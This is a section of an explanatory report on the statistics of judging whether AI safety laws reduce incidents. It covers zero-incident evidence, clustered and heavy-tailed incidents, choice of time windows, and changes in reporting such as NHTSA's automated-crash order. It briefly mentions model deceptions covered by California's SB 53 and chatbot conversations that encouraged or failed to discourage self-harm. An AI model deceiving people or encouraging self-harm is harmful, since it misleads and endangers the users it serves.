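An evaluator might start by thinking that a law is equally likely to halve the rate of incidents or to have no effect. If the evaluator would expect m incidents in the first year without the law, the probability of a year with no incidents is exp(−m/2) if the law halves the rate and exp(−m) if it has no effect. A year with no incidents is therefore exp(m/2) times as likely if the law halves the rate. When m is 1.2, this factor is 1.82, and a year with no incidents raises the probability that the law halves the rate from 50% to about 65%. For a catastrophe with an expected count of 0.05, the factor is 1.025, and the probability rises to 50.6%.

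Assuming a more effective law doesn't strengthen the evidence much. A clean year can multiply the odds by at most exp(m), even if the alternative is a law that prevents every incident. That limit is 3.3 for the common incidents and 1.05 for the catastrophe. A single incident in the first year would also have erased the evidence, and the probability of a halving would have ended at 48%, slightly below where it started.

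The answer also depends on the prior. Someone who gave the law a 10% chance of halving incidents would move to 17% after the clean year, while someone who gave it 80% would move to 88%, so they would still disagree about as much as before. The answer also depends on which effects the evaluator considers. If they initially consider a halving, no effect and a doubling equally likely, the probabilities after the clean year are 58%, 32% and 10%, respectively.

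Winkler and colleagues show that a neutral prior, meant to favour no particular value, does not avoid the problem when there are no events. In their example, doctors give a new contrast agent, a substance that makes organs visible on X-rays, to 167 patients, and none has a serious reaction. The old agent caused such reactions in 0.15% of patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the new agent, twelve times the old risk. A prior that spreads its probability evenly gives almost the same limit, but other priors that statisticians also describe as neutral can bring the limit arbitrarily close to zero.

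Winkler and colleagues recommend a prior based on what the doctors know. If the doctors expect the new agent to be about as risky as the old one, and are 95% sure that it is less than five times as risky, the upper limit becomes 0.11%. The estimated risk for the next patient falls from 0.15% to 0.022%, about a seventh of what it was. That is a large drop from weak evidence, because even at the old risk, 167 patients would have had no reactions 78% of the time. Most of the drop comes from the prior. The curve they chose puts most of its weight on the new agent being almost harmless, with a small chance that it is much worse than the old one, and the absence of reactions removes most of that small chance.

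An evaluator of an AI law should therefore publish the prior and show how the answer changes under other priors. Winkler and colleagues also warn against building caution into the inputs. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare, serious disorder after about 13,000 correct negatives. The researchers' best estimate of the false-alarm rate gave a 5.3% chance that she had the disorder. Using the rule of three's upper limit as a cautious figure for that rate made the disorder look less likely, at 1.8%.

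The same mistake could make a useless law look effective. Suppose a country has no catastrophes in the five years before a law and none in the five years after. The cautious upper limit on the earlier rate is 3/5, or 0.6 a year. An evaluator who used that limit as the expected rate without the law would predict three catastrophes in the later period, see none, and report a significant effect, even though neither period had any. The exact test avoids this error because it examines how incidents are split between the periods, and here there are none to split.

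### Incidents with a shared cause

So far each incident has counted as a separate piece of evidence. Suppose ten hospitals each have one incident before a law and none in an equally long period after it. If the law had no effect and the incidents were independent, the chance that all ten would fall before the law would be 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. If the same faulty software update caused all ten, the chance would be 50%, because it would depend only on whether the update came before or after the law.

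Microsoft's cloud has the same problem, since one physical machine runs several customers' virtual machines, which all fail when it does. Pandey and colleagues model this as a compound Poisson process, in which causes arrive independently and each produces a batch of incidents. If every batch is the same size, the variance of the incident count is its mean multiplied by the batch size. Fifty incidents that arrive in batches of five therefore provide as much information as ten independent ones. To detect a halving of the incident rate with batches of five, an evaluator would need about 245 incidents before the law and 123 after it.

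They argue that engineers can still use the Poisson test when events arrive in batches. If the batches are a fixed size and engineers adjust the significance threshold, the test distinguishes good updates from bad ones as well as it would if each batch were a single event. Choosing the threshold requires knowing the batch size. Microsoft can learn this from its huge number of machines, but 12 incidents are too few to estimate it from. An evaluator with so few incidents would do better to investigate each one and count the causes.

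Often the incidents don't come in obvious batches, but the underlying rate still drifts up and down. The usual model for this is the negative binomial distribution, which Cundill and Alexander describe with the variance

variance = μ + μ²/k

where μ is the mean and k measures how stable the rate is. As k grows, the second term vanishes and the model becomes Poisson. When the evaluator compares one count before the law with one count after it, the variance of the log rate ratio becomes approximately

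1/N0 + 1/N1 + 2/k

Suppose an evaluator has the 49 and 25 incidents from the power calculation. The estimated ratio is 0.51, and the Poisson interval runs from 0.32 to 0.83. If k is 10, meaning the rate typically varies by about a third from one period to the next, the interval runs from 0.19 to 1.39. In that case, the law may have prevented four-fifths of the incidents, increased them by more than a third, or had any effect in between.

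To fix this, the evaluator needs more independent periods, because collecting more incidents within the same two periods leaves the term 2/k unchanged. Pandey and colleagues prove that when a process's rate is drawn at random and then stays fixed, observing it for longer never reduces the uncertainty below the variation in the rate itself. If each generation of AI models has its own incident rate, a record that covers two generations may provide little evidence about a law's effect, however many incidents it contains.

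In medical trials, a Poisson assumption can greatly understate the data needed. Cundill and Alexander discuss a trial of a hookworm vaccine that would measure the number of parasite eggs in stool samples. A few people carry most of the worms, so the dispersion parameter k is only 0.33, and a 90% chance of detecting a 30% reduction requires 505 people in each group. If the eggs were independent, the same formula would give three per group. According to *Temperature-controlled Laminar Airflow (TLA) in symptomatic severe asthma*, the planners of the LASER trial made no allowance for overdispersion and calculated that they needed 222 patients. The variance turned out to be 2.3 times what they had assumed, so they would have needed more than twice as many.

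The infants in the caffeine trial also varied more than a Poisson model allows, as Rose and colleagues point out, so the standard error of 0.014 is probably too small. In the simulations by Liu and colleagues, again with 48 time points, the power to detect a 63% fall dropped from 75% to 45% when the counts were negative binomial with k = 2 instead of Poisson.

### Counting incidents that differ in size

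An incident count gives a minor collision the same weight as a disaster. Suppose that 100 incidents would occur without a law, 99 costing $1 million each and one costing $1 billion. A law that prevents half of the small ones reduces the count by about 50% and the total damage by about 5%. A law that prevents only the large one reduces the damage by 91%, but it reduces the count by only 1%, which no realistic study of incident counts would detect.

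Counts work better when events are similar. Pandey and colleagues report that Microsoft used to track the total downtime of its customers' virtual machines, but switched to counting interruptions. Many short interruptions can ruin an online game while barely changing total downtime. The company could also record that an interruption had happened more reliably than how long it lasted.

The harm from AI incidents probably varies far more. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when rare, extreme events account for much of the total. A common example is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds x is proportional to x^(−a). If a is greater than 1, the worst fraction q of incidents causes a share q^(1 − 1/a) of all damage. If a is 1.2, the worst 1% of incidents cause 46% of the damage.

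Total damage is also an unreliable measure when there are few incidents. A sample of ten incidents has a 90% chance of containing none from the worst 1%, so its average loss will usually be far below the true average. When one of the worst appears, it accounts for most of the total. An evaluator could instead count serious and minor incidents separately, so that a fall in minor collisions doesn't hide a rise in deaths. But each category then has fewer incidents, and the most serious category, which laws like SB 53 aim at, may have none.

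## Why does a long record before the law not make up for a short one after it?

When few incidents have followed a law, adding more years of data from before it makes the estimate of the law's effect only slightly more precise, and can make it worse. An evaluator might collect such data by searching old news reports, for example. Other fields also often have more data from before a change than from after it. The simulations in *Meta-analysis of incidence rate data in the presence of zero events* were based on studies of suicide prevention measures, which typically had this imbalance.

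### The limit set by the shorter period

The variance of the logarithm of the rate ratio is roughly 1/N0 + 1/N1, where N0 and N1 are the numbers of incidents before and after the law, so a longer record before the law shrinks only the first term. With 40 incidents before the law and 4 after, the 95% confidence interval runs from the estimated ratio divided by 2.8 to the estimated ratio multiplied by 2.8. Adding 360 incidents before the law reduces that factor only to 2.7, and it never falls below about 2.66, however far back the record goes. Adding 4 incidents after the law instead reduces it to 2.1.

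If the estimated ratio is 0.5, the narrowest possible interval is therefore about 0.19 to 1.33. The formula is rough for a count as small as 4, but an exact calculation that treats the earlier rate as perfectly known gives a similar interval, 0.14 to 1.28. With either interval, the law may have prevented most incidents or caused some.

The hypothetical country with 12 incidents in the ten years before its law and none in the year after has the same problem. If the law did nothing, the exact test gives a 32% chance that all 12 would fall before it. Even if a longer record established that the earlier rate was exactly 1.2 a year, the chance of a first year without incidents would be exp(−1.2), or 30%. The upper limit on the rate ratio would fall only from 2.8 to 2.5, so the law could still have more than doubled the rate.

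If the law halves this country's rate to 0.6 incidents a year, an endless record before the law would shorten the wait for an answer from about 42 years to about 27. Detecting a halving with 80% power takes about 25 incidents after the law when the two periods are equally long, and about 16 when the earlier record is endless.

A similar imbalance affects studies with much more data. Scotland introduced a minimum price per unit of alcohol in May 2018. In *Sample size requirements to evaluate policies in addiction research*, Beard, Brown and Shahab (2025) simulated an evaluation of its effect on hospital admissions, with 160 months of data before the policy and 20 after it. The evaluation had 80% power to detect a change in trend of 2.3 fewer admissions per 100,000 people each month. Other researchers had attributed a 4.1% fall in admissions to the policy. Beard and colleagues convert this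 to about 1.3 fewer each month and describe the two figures as consistent. But a study designed to detect a change of 2.3 would probably miss one of 1.3, even with more than thirteen years of earlier data.

### What the earlier years can add

A long record before the law still helps the evaluator estimate what would have happened without it. If monthly counts follow a straight trend and vary around it by the same amount throughout, doubling the length of the record makes the slope estimate about 2.8 times as precise. Having several years of earlier data also helps in estimating seasonal patterns.

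The earlier years also show how much the incident rate varies on its own. If a country's count has often halved from one year to the next, another halving after a law is weak evidence that the law worked. If the rate typically varies by about a third from one period to the next, allowing for this variation raises the smallest possible factor for 4 incidents from 2.66 to about 3.2.

A long record before the law helps only if the old data describe the same kind of risk as the new data. Lopez Bernal and colleagues explain that more time points increase statistical power, but a longer record is not always better if trends have changed substantially. They recommend plotting the data from before the intervention to look for such changes. In AI, old incidents may involve systems that nobody uses any more.

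### How the choice of window changes the answer

Suppose the country's 12 incidents came in the order 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, with 2 in the first seven years and 10 in the last three, and that 2 incidents, rather than none, occurred in the year after the law. The full record averages 1.2 incidents a year, which gives a rate ratio of 1.67, so the law appears to have increased incidents by two-thirds. The last three years average 3.33, which gives a ratio of 0.6, so the law appears to have cut incidents by 40%. An exponential trend fitted to all ten years predicts 8.2 incidents for the next year, which gives a ratio of 0.24.

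None of these estimates is statistically significant, but a minister who wanted good news could report the second or third, and an opponent could report the first. The additional seven years contain only 2 incidents, so including them hardly improves precision. The standard error of the log ratio drops from 0.77 to 0.76, while the estimate changes from a large fall to a large rise.

The best window depends on why incidents became more common. Chance is an unlikely explanation. If the rate had been constant, at least 10 of the 12 incidents would fall in the last three years only about once in 5,000 times. The average of the full record is therefore a poor guide to what would have happened next. If people were using the same systems more, the evaluator can divide by exposure and keep the older data. If new systems had replaced the old ones, dropping the older data makes more sense. If the 5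 incidents in the last year were partly bad luck, regression toward the mean would make even the three-year average too high, and the projected trend much too high.

Evaluators can avoid choosing a convenient window by fixing it before they see any data from after the law. They should give a reason for the choice, such as the date when the current kind of system came into wide use, and report the results for several other windows. If incidents appear to rise under some reasonable windows and fall under others, as in this example, the record isn't enough to determine which happened.

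An evaluator can also repeat the analysis with placebo dates, when no law took effect. If the method often finds large "effects" on those dates, a similar result for the real law is weak evidence that the law worked. For seven of the ten years before the law, the evaluator can compare the year's count with the average of the three years before it. In three of those seven years, the count fell to zero from an average of a third of an incident a year, a larger proportional fall than the 40% fall after the law.

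Going from a third of an incident to zero is hardly a change, which shows how unstable ratios are with such small numbers. Even if the year after the law had shown the largest fall of the eight, that would happen by chance about one time in eight. Reducing that chance to one in twenty would require 19 placebo years. A long record helps, but only if the older years are comparable with the recent ones.

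### Projecting a trend further into the future

Collecting data for longer after the law means projecting the counterfactual further beyond the data that support it, and the effect of a small error in the slope grows with every year of the projection. Suppose 12 incidents were spread evenly over the ten years before the law. An evaluator who assumes a constant rate can estimate it to within a factor of about 1.8 either way, using a 95% interval. One who fits an exponential trend can predict the expected count only to within a factor of 3.4 for the first year after the law, 4.8 for the third and 7.0 for the fifth. All these figures assume that the trend continues unchanged, which is doubtful for AI.

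In *Estimating effects of health policy interventions using interrupted time-series analyses* (2022), Jiang, Feng and colleagues tested how much a longer record before a policy improves such forecasts. They simulated 18 years of monthly death rates, based on data for Lithuanian men, with a policy that began in year 5, 9 or 13. They created 1,000 datasets for each setting and estimated how many deaths the policy prevented in its first year.

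Jiang and colleagues forecast deaths using only data from before a policy began. In one setting, where the true number of deaths was 120, the 95% interval ran from 24 to 213 if the policy began in year 5, and from 44 to 192 if it began in year 13. The eight extra years of data narrowed the interval by only about a fifth. Much of the remaining uncertainty probably came from random variation in the year after the policy, which more data from before the policy can't reduce.

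### When a law starts to have an effect

So far we have treated the law as having a single starting date, but companies may change their behaviour when a bill passes, when it takes effect, or some time later.

Suppose companies cause 12 incidents a year, and a law halves that rate, but they start complying three months before it takes effect. The last year before the law takes effect will average 10.5 incidents and the first year after will average 6, so the estimated ratio will be 0.57 instead of 0.5. Averaging over the ten years before the law brings the ratio down to about 0.51, because the three unusual months count for less. But those months strongly influence a fitted trend, because they come at the end of the line. The evaluator can avoid the problem by ending the pre-period when the law passed, or when companies first expected it to pass, and leaving out the months until it took effect.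 This removes only a few months from the longer period.

Leaving out months after the law takes effect reduces precision much more. Lopez Bernal and colleagues advise researchers to define the period in which an intervention is being introduced, so they can treat it separately. For example, England introduced plain packaging for tobacco in May 2016 but gave shops until May 2017 to stop selling branded packs. An evaluator of an AI law with a similar transition year might leave that year out. If 4 of the 8 incidents in the first two years occurred in the transition year, only 4 remain. Even if the earlier rate is known perfectly, the factor for the confidence interval rises from 2.0 to 2.66. For a country that expects 1.2 incidents a year and has none in the first two years, leaving out the first year raises the probability of seeing no incidents under an ineffective law from 9% to 30%.

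Laws with several starting dates divide the data further. If three duties take effect a year apart and 4 incidents occur each year, there are 12 incidents in the three years after the first duty starts, but all three duties apply only to the 4 in the third year. An evaluator who treats the first date as the start of the whole law will mix the effects of a partial law with those of the complete one.

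Some laws take time to work even after every duty applies. Suppose a law eventually halves incidents, but its effect builds up steadily over two years. In the first year, its effect averages a quarter of the full effect, so the rate ratio for that year is 0.875. Even with an unlimited record before the law, detecting that ratio with 80% power would require about 440 incidents in the first year, compared with 16 for an immediate halving.

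Jiang and colleagues simulated a delay of the same length. In one setting, a policy prevented 33 deaths in its first year, instead of the 172 it would have prevented without the delay. When they wrongly assumed an immediate and constant effect, their model estimated that the policy prevented between 74 and 107, depending on when it began. Their 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect in 87% to 89% of datasets when they modelled the delay correctly, but in as few as 4% when they ignored it. That worst case was a policy that began in year 13 and had a large effect.

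Forecasting from the earlier data avoided this mistake because it required no assumption about how quickly the policy worked. The average estimate was between 32 and 34 deaths prevented, close to the true 33. But the intervals were so wide that an evaluator with a single dataset could not have told whether the policy had prevented any deaths. When the policy began in year 5, for example, the interval ran from −60 to 124.

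Evaluators therefore need to choose a likely delay in advance, based on how the law is supposed to work, and then check whether other delays change the result. Lopez Bernal and colleagues note that the design suits outcomes that respond quickly or after a clearly defined delay. Lung cancer would have been a poor choice for studying the Italian smoking ban, because it takes a long and variable time to develop. Some AI duties may act quickly, such as a requirement to shut down a dangerous system. A duty to publish safety plans would probably take longer, since companies have to write the plans and then change how they develop models.

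### How few time points are enough?

Researchers have proposed minimums for an interrupted time series, such as 6, 8 or 12 time points on each side of the intervention. Published studies usually have more. *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies* examined 200 of them and found a median of 48 points in total.

Van Leeuwen, Lugtig and Feskens (2024), in *The performance of interrupted time series designs*, argue that a short series can be enough. They wanted to know how much school closures during the COVID-19 pandemic hurt Dutch primary school pupils' mathematics, and pupils took only two tests a year. They simulated 1,000 datasets for each of 384 combinations of settings, which included 6 to 20 tests, 100 to 1,500 pupils per test, and effects of 1% to 30% of a year's normal progress.

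Twelve tests of 1,100 pupils each were enough to detect a sudden loss of 15% of a year's progress with 80% power. Detecting a 30% loss took only 8 tests of 500 pupils each. (The paper's abstract gives 1,100 pupils and 12 tests for the 30% loss, which conflicts with its results.) Small effects were much harder to detect. All the simulations used the same level of random variation in the scores.

These results depend on averaging many pupils' scores at each point. The average of 1,100 independent scores has about one thirty-third of the random error of a single score, so a few averages can show a clear pattern. The typical random error in a count of incidents is about 3% for 1,100 incidents and about 50% for 4. A short series might therefore be enough for a common type of incident, such as a scam that thousands of people report each month, but not for one that happens a few times a year.

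In *Sample size and power considerations for ordinary least squares interrupted time series*, Hawley, Ali and colleagues (2019) simulated how often a health event occurred in a population. Even with a moderate effect and 12 time points both before and after the intervention, most analyses had too little power if there were few people at each point. Van Leeuwen and colleagues think their own results were more favourable because their outcome varied less and the number of pupils stayed the same.

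The real data also show what can go wrong when there are few points after the event. One group of 42,633 pupils had taken only three tests since the first school closure. The simplest model estimated that their annual progress had slowed by 7 points. Adding a separate effect for the second closure reduced the estimated slowdown to 2 points, while allowing for a curved trend instead gave an increase of 25 points. Making both changes gave an increase of 39 points. The large number of pupils did not make up for having only three test dates. In a second group, with five tests after the closure, either change alone affected the estimate much less, but making both still gave an implausible increase.

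Linden (2025) simulated 10,000 datasets for each scenario in *A Comprehensive Simulation Study to Evaluate the Effect Size and Study Length*, with series of 10 to 100 time points. Results with 10 points were unreliable, and Linden advises caution with fewer than 20. Detecting a 5% change in trend took between 5.8 and 8.3 years of monthly data, depending on how strongly neighbouring months were correlated. For a sudden change in level, it made little difference whether the intervention came a third, half or two-thirds of the way through, but those splits are all much more even than ten years of data before a law and one year after it.

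Short series can also make researchers too confident. *Evaluation of statistical methods used in the analysis of interrupted time series* (Turner, Forbes and colleagues, 2021) compared six methods in 800 scenarios, with 10,000 datasets per scenario and series of 6 to 100 time points. The estimates were right on average, but every method underestimated the correlation between neighbouring points, so the confidence intervals were generally too narrow. The standard test for this correlation performed poorly unless the series was long and the correlation was strong.

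Linden simulated continuous outcomes rather than counts, as did Turner and colleagues. Beard and colleagues published tables of the power that different series would have, but warn that the tables may not apply to event data, which can vary much more. Liu and colleagues did simulate counts. When neighbouring time points were uncorrelated, their model's power to detect a 63% fall dropped from 75% with 48 time points to 15% with 18.

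Linden suggests that researchers with a short study could record the outcome weekly instead of monthly. This can help with a continuous outcome, such as a clinic's billing, because each week provides a new measurement. It helps much less with rare incidents. If 12 incidents occurred over ten years, counting them by week instead of by year adds no incidents and leaves at least 508 of the 520 weeks with a count of zero. Liu and colleagues left excess zeros to later work, along with interventions that take time to reach full strength.

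## What if the law also changes what gets counted?

The calculations for the hypothetical country assumed that exposure, the definition of an incident and the completeness of the record stayed the same for eleven years. In practice, AI use grows quickly, and a safety law often changes what counts as an incident and who has to report one. An evaluator who ignores these changes can mistake a change in how complete the record is for a change in how dangerous the technology is.

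### Three ratios in one count

The expected number of incidents in a record is the product of the incident rate, the exposure and the reporting share, which is the fraction of incidents that enter the record. If coding agents cause 3 incidents per million hours, work for 10 million hours, and have a reporting share of 30%, the record should contain about 3 × 10 × 0.3 = 9 incidents. Dividing the count after a law by the count before it gives

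observed count ratio = true rate ratio × exposure ratio × reporting-share ratio

The true rate ratio here compares the rates before and after the law, so it includes any existing trend.

Suppose 100 incidents happen each year before a law passes, and 30 of them are recorded. The law halves the true rate and raises the reporting share from 30% to 60%, while exposure stays the same. Now 50 incidents happen each year, and 30 are recorded. The observed ratio is 0.5 × 1 × 2 = 1, so the law appears to have had no effect even though it prevented 50 incidents a year.

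Exposure can matter just as much. For the country with 12 incidents in ten years and none in the next, the 32% chance of a clean year was based on that year's share of the total time. If exposure varies, the evaluator should use the year's share of total exposure instead. Suppose exposure doubled every year. The ten years before the law contain 1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 512 = 1,023 units of exposure, and the year after it contains 1,024. If the law had no effect, the probability that all 12 incidents would fall before it is (1,023 / 2,047)^12, or about 0.0002, so the minister now seems to have very strong evidence.

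But that calculation assumes that the rate per unit of exposure was constant before the law. A constant rate would have put about half of the 12 incidents in the tenth year. If they came at roughly one a year instead, the rate per unit of exposure was already halving every year. If that trend had continued, the expected number of incidents in the year after the law would have been about 1.2, and the chance of none would have been about 30%.

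A change in reporting could also make the opponent's argument plausible again. If the law had no effect on incidents but made companies more secretive, and the reporting share fell from 60% to 10%, the 1,024 units after the law would produce only as many recorded incidents as 171 units did before it. The probability of an empty record would then rise from 0.0002 to 0.16, even though the counts would still be 12 and 0.

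### How a law alters the record

A new duty to report can multiply the number of recorded incidents even if no more incidents occur. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that medical device manufacturers file 90% of the reports in a central US drug and device database because the law requires them to. If those manufacturers had filed nothing before the duty began, the number of reports would have grown tenfold with no change in device safety.

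A law's definition of an incident can also change the count. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim describe, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm. If a law added harmless events in that proportion to a record of harmful ones, the count would rise more than fivefold. California's SB 53, for example, covers some deceptions by a model that harm nobody. A narrower definition lowers the count, and a vague one lets companies decide what to leave out. When the US road safety regulator was unclear about which documents on safety defects it wanted, some car manufacturers denied that their defects were related to safety, and one of them later recalled vehicles for the same defects.

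A fine for failing to report should raise the share of incidents that get reported, but the threat of a lawsuit over the incident itself may lower it. Wei and Heim mention a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. Firms that expect lawsuits may also keep fewer documents and so have less to report.

They also describe research by Kesari (2023) on US data breach laws. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. An evaluator counting companies' notifications might have seen a rise, because companies had to disclose more breaches. Complaints were a better measure because companies did not control them, although publicity about a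 new law could change how often consumers complain.

Media attention matters most for databases built from news reports. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm among US users. It found two such conversations for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Only 12 entries matched in 2025, and most of the total presumably comes from three that summarise many cases. One of those three drew on a statement by OpenAI about its users. A law requiring such disclosures could therefore raise the count by thousands without making chatbot conversations more dangerous.

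### Incidents that arrive late

Even if the share of incidents that eventually get reported stays constant, the most recent months look safer than they were because some reports take months to arrive. Suppose 10 incidents happen every month, and a database receives 40% of the reports within one month, 70% within two, 90% within three and all of them within four. An evaluator who opens it today will find 4 incidents for the latest month, 7 for the month before and 9 for the month before that. If a law took effect three months ago, the database will show 20 incidents since then instead of 30, and the law will appear to have cut incidents by a third.

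To correct for late reports, the evaluator divides each month's count by the fraction of reports that normally arrive by that time. Here 4/0.4, 7/0.7 and 9/0.9 all give 10. Estimating those fractions requires the date of each past incident and the date it entered the record. The estimate should use only incidents old enough for late reports to have arrived, or the delays will look too short. The correction also magnifies chance variation, so one extra report in the latest month adds 2.5 incidents to the corrected figure.

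Dividing a count of zero by the share of reports received so far still gives zero, so the evaluator has to shorten the post-period instead. If the database has received on average 70% of the reports it will eventually get for the hypothetical country's first year, that year provides as much evidence as 0.7 of a fully reported year. The chance of recording no incidents if the law has no effect then rises from 32% to 44%.

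Waiting a few months accounts for late reports, but not for incidents that nobody ever reports. A law can also change the reporting delay, for example by setting a deadline. Reporting fractions estimated from the period before the law would then be wrong for the period after it.

### The US crash reporting order

In June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, issued a Standing General Order on crashes involving automated driving. According to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021), the agency served the order on 108 companies. The companies had to report certain crashes if an automated driving system or a Level 2 driver assistance system had been in use within the 30 seconds before the crash. An automated driving system does all the driving under at least some conditions,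 as in a robotaxi. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed while a human driver watches the road.

Before the new order, NHTSA had little systematic information about crashes involving automated driving systems or Level 2 systems. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explain that manufacturers already filed quarterly reports on some deaths and injuries, but these did not identify vehicles with either kind of system. Manufacturers had to report a death only if somebody alleged a defect. Under the new order, companies reported 130 crashes involving automated driving systems by 15 May 2022, according to NHTSA's *Summary Report* (2022). ASA's *NHTSA Releases Crash Data for High Tech Vehicles* (2022) counts 392 crashes involving Level 2 systems. Of the 130 crashes, 108 caused no reported injuries and one caused serious injuries. One report, about a prototype vehicle,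 led to a software recall, which may have prevented later crashes.

These first counts have no baseline. Before the order, NHTSA relied on news stories, owner complaints, voluntary contact from companies and the quarterly reports, so nobody knows how many similar crashes happened in the previous year. Comparing the 130 crashes reported under the order with the few known from before it would make it look as if the order had caused a surge in crashes. California, where 90 of the 130 crashes happened, may have a partial baseline because companies testing self-driving cars there already had to report collisions.

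Comparisons between companies are also unreliable. NHTSA does not require companies to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* also warns that a manufacturer whose cars transmit crash data automatically may report more crashes than one that relies on customers to get in touch. If a manufacturer adds this technology to its cars, it will report a larger share of its crashes even if the rules stay the same. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that the reports are valuable for monitoring incidents, but that comparing risks also requires a measure of exposure.

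NHTSA has since amended the order three times. In August 2021, the *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) moved reporting to a new website but did not change the reporting criteria, so it should not have affected the counts much. The *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025, changed much more.

| | Before 16 June 2025 | Since 16 June 2025 |
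|---|---|---|
| Minor crash with an automated driving system | Reportable with any property damage | Reportable if damage exceeds $1,000, or if the vehicle hit something or was the only one involved |
| Level 2 crash whose only serious consequence was a tow-away | Reportable | Not reportable |
| Crash involving several companies | Each company reports | Usually one company reports |
| Crash with a death or hospital treatment | Report due within one day | Report due within five days |
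| Month without any crashes | Company files a report confirming this | No report needed |

The first three changes reduce the number of reports even if driving is no safer. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that the new limits on minor crashes were meant to filter out many crashes in which another vehicle hit a stationary one. These may have been common, since the damage in the 2022 data was most often to the rear of the automated vehicle. Under the last change, companies no longer confirm that they had no crashes in a given month, so a month without reports could mean either that there were none or that the company failed to report them.

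NHTSA publishes the data from before and after 16 June 2025 in separate files. An evaluator who joined them without adjustment might credit a safety law passed that summer with a drop in reports caused by the narrower criteria. An increase in driving could also hide that drop. In 2026, NHTSA estimated that it would receive about 5,425 initial reports a year on automated driving systems, more than 30 times the pace of the first ten months, despite the narrower criteria. Growth in miles driven probably explains most of that increase. NHTSA also plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which could change the series again.

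### Repairing a broken series

If exposure has changed, the evaluator can look for a denominator elsewhere. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) did this for 648 crashes that Waymo, a robotaxi company, reported in four metropolitan areas between June 2025 and April 2026. It used Waymo's published mileage totals to estimate that the cars drove about 116 million miles in that time, which gives 5.6 crashes per million miles.

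The same figures give 2.9 crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 10.2 in Austin, but this comparison is less reliable. The estimate divided the recent miles between cities according to each city's share of all the miles Waymo had driven by the end of 2025. If Austin's service had grown faster than the others, the estimate of its recent mileage would be too low and its crash rate too high. Even exact mileage would help only if driving conditions were about as risky after a law as before it. A company that moved from quiet suburbs into city centres could have more crashes per mile even if the law worked.

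For most AI harms, nobody publishes a measure of exposure like mileage. Mengesha and colleagues suggest combining partial sources, such as census data and surveys about scams, to estimate how many people are exposed to fraud using cloned voices. If the highest plausible estimate is more than 100 times the lowest, they recommend giving no estimate.

If the law changes the definition of a reportable event, the evaluator can restrict the analysis to events that were reportable both before and after the change, such as crashes that caused a death, a hospital visit or an air bag deployment. This assumes that companies reported nearly all of these events in both periods, or at least the same share of them. That is doubtful for Level 2 systems, because most of the cars are privately owned and the manufacturer may never hear about a crash. The evaluator also has to assume that the law affected serious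 and minor events similarly, or else limit the conclusion to serious ones. There may be very few serious events to analyze. Only one of the first 130 crashes, for example, caused serious injuries.

An evaluator can also recount the older events under the new definition. This is easiest when the new definition is narrower. For the 2025 amendment, an evaluator could remove older Level 2 crashes that qualified only because of a tow-away, and merge duplicate reports using the incident numbers that NHTSA assigns. Applying the $1,000 threshold would be harder, because the evaluator would have to estimate the damage from old descriptions, some of which companies have asked NHTSA to keep confidential. The recount is reliable only if the old reports contain enough detail and the people classifying them apply the same standard to both periods. If the new definition is broader, the evaluator has to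 search for older events that nobody had to report at the time. Some will have left no record, so the count from before the law will be too low and the law will look less effective than it was.

When the reporting share has changed, the evaluator may be able to set upper and lower limits on it. Suppose recorded incidents fall from 40 to 30 in equally long periods with the same exposure, so the observed ratio is 0.75. If the reporting share was between 30% and 50% before the law and between 60% and 90% after it, the true ratio is at least 0.75 × 0.3/0.9 = 0.25 and at most 0.75 × 0.5/0.6 = 0.63. The law would appear to have reduced incidents even in the worst case. Allowing for chance variation in the two counts widens the range to between 0.16 and 1.00, so the evaluator can't quite rule out that the law had no effect. Both ranges assume that the limits on the reporting share are correct.

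Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are less sensitive to reporting bias than absolute numbers, provided that the bias is stable. A law that changes reporting makes the bias unstable. Under their method for combining uncertain estimates, an evaluator who knows the reporting share in each period only to within a factor of 2, with independent errors, knows the ratio of the shares only to within a factor of about 2.7. Having only 4 incidents after the law creates as much uncertainty, but collecting more incidents does not reduce the uncertainty from reporting.

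The evaluator would need to study the reporting itself, for example by checking how many incidents in one source also appear in another. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the United States reach the aviation regulator's reporting systems. If at least that share of AI incidents were reported both before and after a law, changes in reporting could alter the estimated rate ratio by no more than about a tenth.

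## What have before-and-after tests of AI rules found?

Abraham and colleagues used the AI Incident Database to compare the months before and after 39 events that might have changed how often AI systems caused harm. The events, 17 about self-driving cars and 22 about deepfakes, included laws, company policies, international declarations and fatal crashes. Nobody knows what share of incidents enters the database, so a difference between the two periods may reflect a change in reporting. The small counts also make the comparisons less reliable.

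### Seventeen events for self-driving cars

Abraham and colleagues tested whether self-driving incidents changed after three fatal crashes, eight regulatory actions, three company decisions and three steps in deployment, using a record of 75 incidents over 128 months. For each event, they compared the monthly average in the six months before with that in the six months after, and expressed the difference in standard deviations of the monthly series. They used a t-test, which weighs the difference between two averages against the variation within each group. It gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the event had no effect.

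They then corrected for the number of tests. If none of the 17 events had an effect and the tests were independent, there would be a 58% chance that at least one would look significant at the 5% level. The correction raises the p-values to limit the expected share of false alarms among the significant results. After the correction, none of the 17 events was significant, and the seven results they list individually all had a p-value of 0.705.

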